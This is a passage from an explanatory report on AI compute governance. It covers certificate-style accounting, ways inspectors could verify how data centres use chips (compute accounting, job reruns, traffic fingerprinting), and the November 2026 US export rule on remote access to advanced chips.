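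The accounts can differ widely from the physical flow of electricity, as they do in Norway. Nearly all of Norway's electricity comes from hydropower and wind, but its producers sell many of their certificates abroad. On paper, a Norwegian household without certificates uses mostly fossil and nuclear power, and a German office that bought them uses Norwegian hydropower, although the sale changes neither country's power stations.

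Certificate sales might still encourage new wind farms if the extra income were large enough. Bjørn and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Climate Change*, tested how much certificates had contributed to the progress of companies with climate targets. Between 2015 and 2019, the companies' combined emissions from purchased electricity appeared to fall fast enough to match the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Without the reductions claimed through certificates, they did not fall that fast. Many certificates come from plants that would have run anyway, so buying one often adds little or no renewable generation. Long contracts that help a developer finance a new plant are more likely to add some.

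A market in flagged hours could have the same result as the market in renewable certificates, although companies pay extra to get a certificate and would pay extra to avoid a flag. Operators would sell the flagged hours to customers whose work already met the conditions, such as hospitals or film studios, and the unflagged hours to customers whose work did not. Every account would balance, but probably nobody would change what they did until unflagged hours ran short.

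Timing weakens the certificates further. European certificates are generally valid for a year, so a company can match electricity used on a January night with solar power from the previous July. The EU decided this was too loose for producers of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so from 2030 those producers must match their power use hour by hour. A compute ledger could require hourly matching from the start, since schedulers already record when each job begins and ends.

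### Checking the meter

Cloud companies already meter their customers to bill them, but a bill gives a supplier weak evidence of compute use. The operator keeps the log and wants the sale, and the customer has no reason to correct the log if both want to hide the work. To check it, the supplier needs measurements that neither the operator nor the customer controls.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, which resembles a nuclear material balance. An inspector estimates a site's total computation and how much of it the operator's declared jobs account for. If the two amounts nearly match, the operator cannot have done much undeclared work on those chips.

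Small gaps in the accounting add up over time. If inspectors could account for 95% of the hours at the site with 10,000 chips, 360,000 chip-hours would remain unexplained each month. By the Commission's formula, that is enough for a small language model like the one in its example. An operator that saved its work and continued each month could reach 10²⁵ operations in about 16 months. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained hours from month to month, or account for more than 95%.

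Inspectors could measure the total with sensors outside the chips, for instance on the power supply, and check the declared jobs by rerunning parts of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests rerunning them in a data centre that all sides trust, since the operator would have to hand over code and data. A small sample could be enough. If 5% of 2,000 declared jobs were false, rerunning 50 jobs chosen at random would find at least one false job more than 90% of the time. An operator who hid all the work in a single false job would be much harder to catch, so inspectors would want to choose large jobs more often.

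An operator could also declare that a job took 1 million hours when it needed only 800,000, and use the rest for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes an option in which the inspector assumes that declared jobs ran efficiently. That would leave the extra 200,000 hours unexplained, but an honest company with slow software would look just as suspicious.

Sensors alone probably cannot show what a job was for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that sorting jobs by power use is likely to be difficult when the operator is trying to deceive the inspector. It adds that temporary access to the code might make this feasible, since inspectors could then learn what the power use of each kind of job looks like.

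*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a leading machine learning conference, instead proposes monitoring the data centre's connection to the outside world. A device would record the time and a "hash", or digital fingerprint, of everything that goes in or out. The hash reveals nothing useful about the content, but any change to the content would produce a different hash. The inspector can later ask the operator to show that the declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. An operator could still train a secret model inside the cluster but would have trouble getting it out over the network. Somebody might carry it out on a disk, so the site would also need guards.

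The paper leaves others to decide which jobs should be allowed and to find any chips that the operator has not declared. A second data centre with no device on its cable would defeat the scheme, so any ledger of compute hours depends on a reliable register of chips.

Evidence could also come from attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of the software it has loaded. An attestation might show that the chips ran an approved program, but it would not show the purpose, because the same program could train a model on weather records or weapons data.

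Commercial data centres already use two parts of this system, billing meters and schedulers, every day, and Nvidia's newest chips can prove that they are genuine. Rerunning jobs, fingerprinting traffic and estimating work from power use are still research proposals, and no government appears to have used them together to check a commercial site whose operator had a reason to cheat.

### What the law now requires

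Until recently, American export rules did not apply to rented compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

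The November 2026 rule now requires a licence if a foreign data centre gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts that threshold at 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s. The customer with 1 million chip-hours a month would use about 1,390 H100s on average, or 22 million TPP, which would put the site over the limit.

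The rule's threshold is based on capacity, with no reference to time. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a day would use 19,200 chip-hours and exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP, while one that rented 700 for a year would use more than 6 million chip-hours and stay below it. Capacity is much easier to check than hours, since the contract gives the number of chips. But customers sometimes share chips. If a site rented 1,500 H100s to Chinese customers for half of each day, it is unclear whether BIS would count all 1,500 or the average of 750, which is just under the threshold. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up capacity among the main points on which companies should send BIS comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

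BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", sites that share work as if they were one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer between two buildings on the same network. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would be a physical form of operator choice and would make counting easier for both sides.

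A second test applies to a site's main customer. BIS now says that a restriction dating from 2023 already covered chips exported for a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total compute, and it has told companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Nvidia similarly will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A customer's share depends on whether it is measured against hours used or hours available. At the example site, a customer that used 3 million hours in a month when the chips were 70% busy would have 60% of the hours used but only 42% of the hours available.

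Exporters must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. The duty extends to customers who train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that identifying customers will be hard where they share chips, jobs move between sites and intermediaries come between the operator and the user.

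The rule still creates nothing like a ledger of hours. Some exporters must file monthly reports, but those list hardware shipments. Nobody has to report how many hours each customer used, so BIS would learn of a change in use from an investigation, a company's own admission or a refusal to answer questions.

One exemption depends on what the compute is used for. Sites need no licence for compute that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or videos for users, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. A bill for compute hours doesn't show whether they were spent ranking videos or training a chatbot. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. How much of that business is exempt will depend on how BIS interprets the wording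 and whether it checks how the compute is used.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, and then issued the rule without one. A data centre that already serves Chinese customers above the threshold must obtain a licence by about 17 February 2027 to continue.

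Data centres in the United States are outside the rule, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company turned away in Johor could, for now, try to rent the same chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the government to address this. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers are and report those who train large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The proposal would have created the first regular government record of who rents American compute and for what, but it does not appear to have become a final rule.
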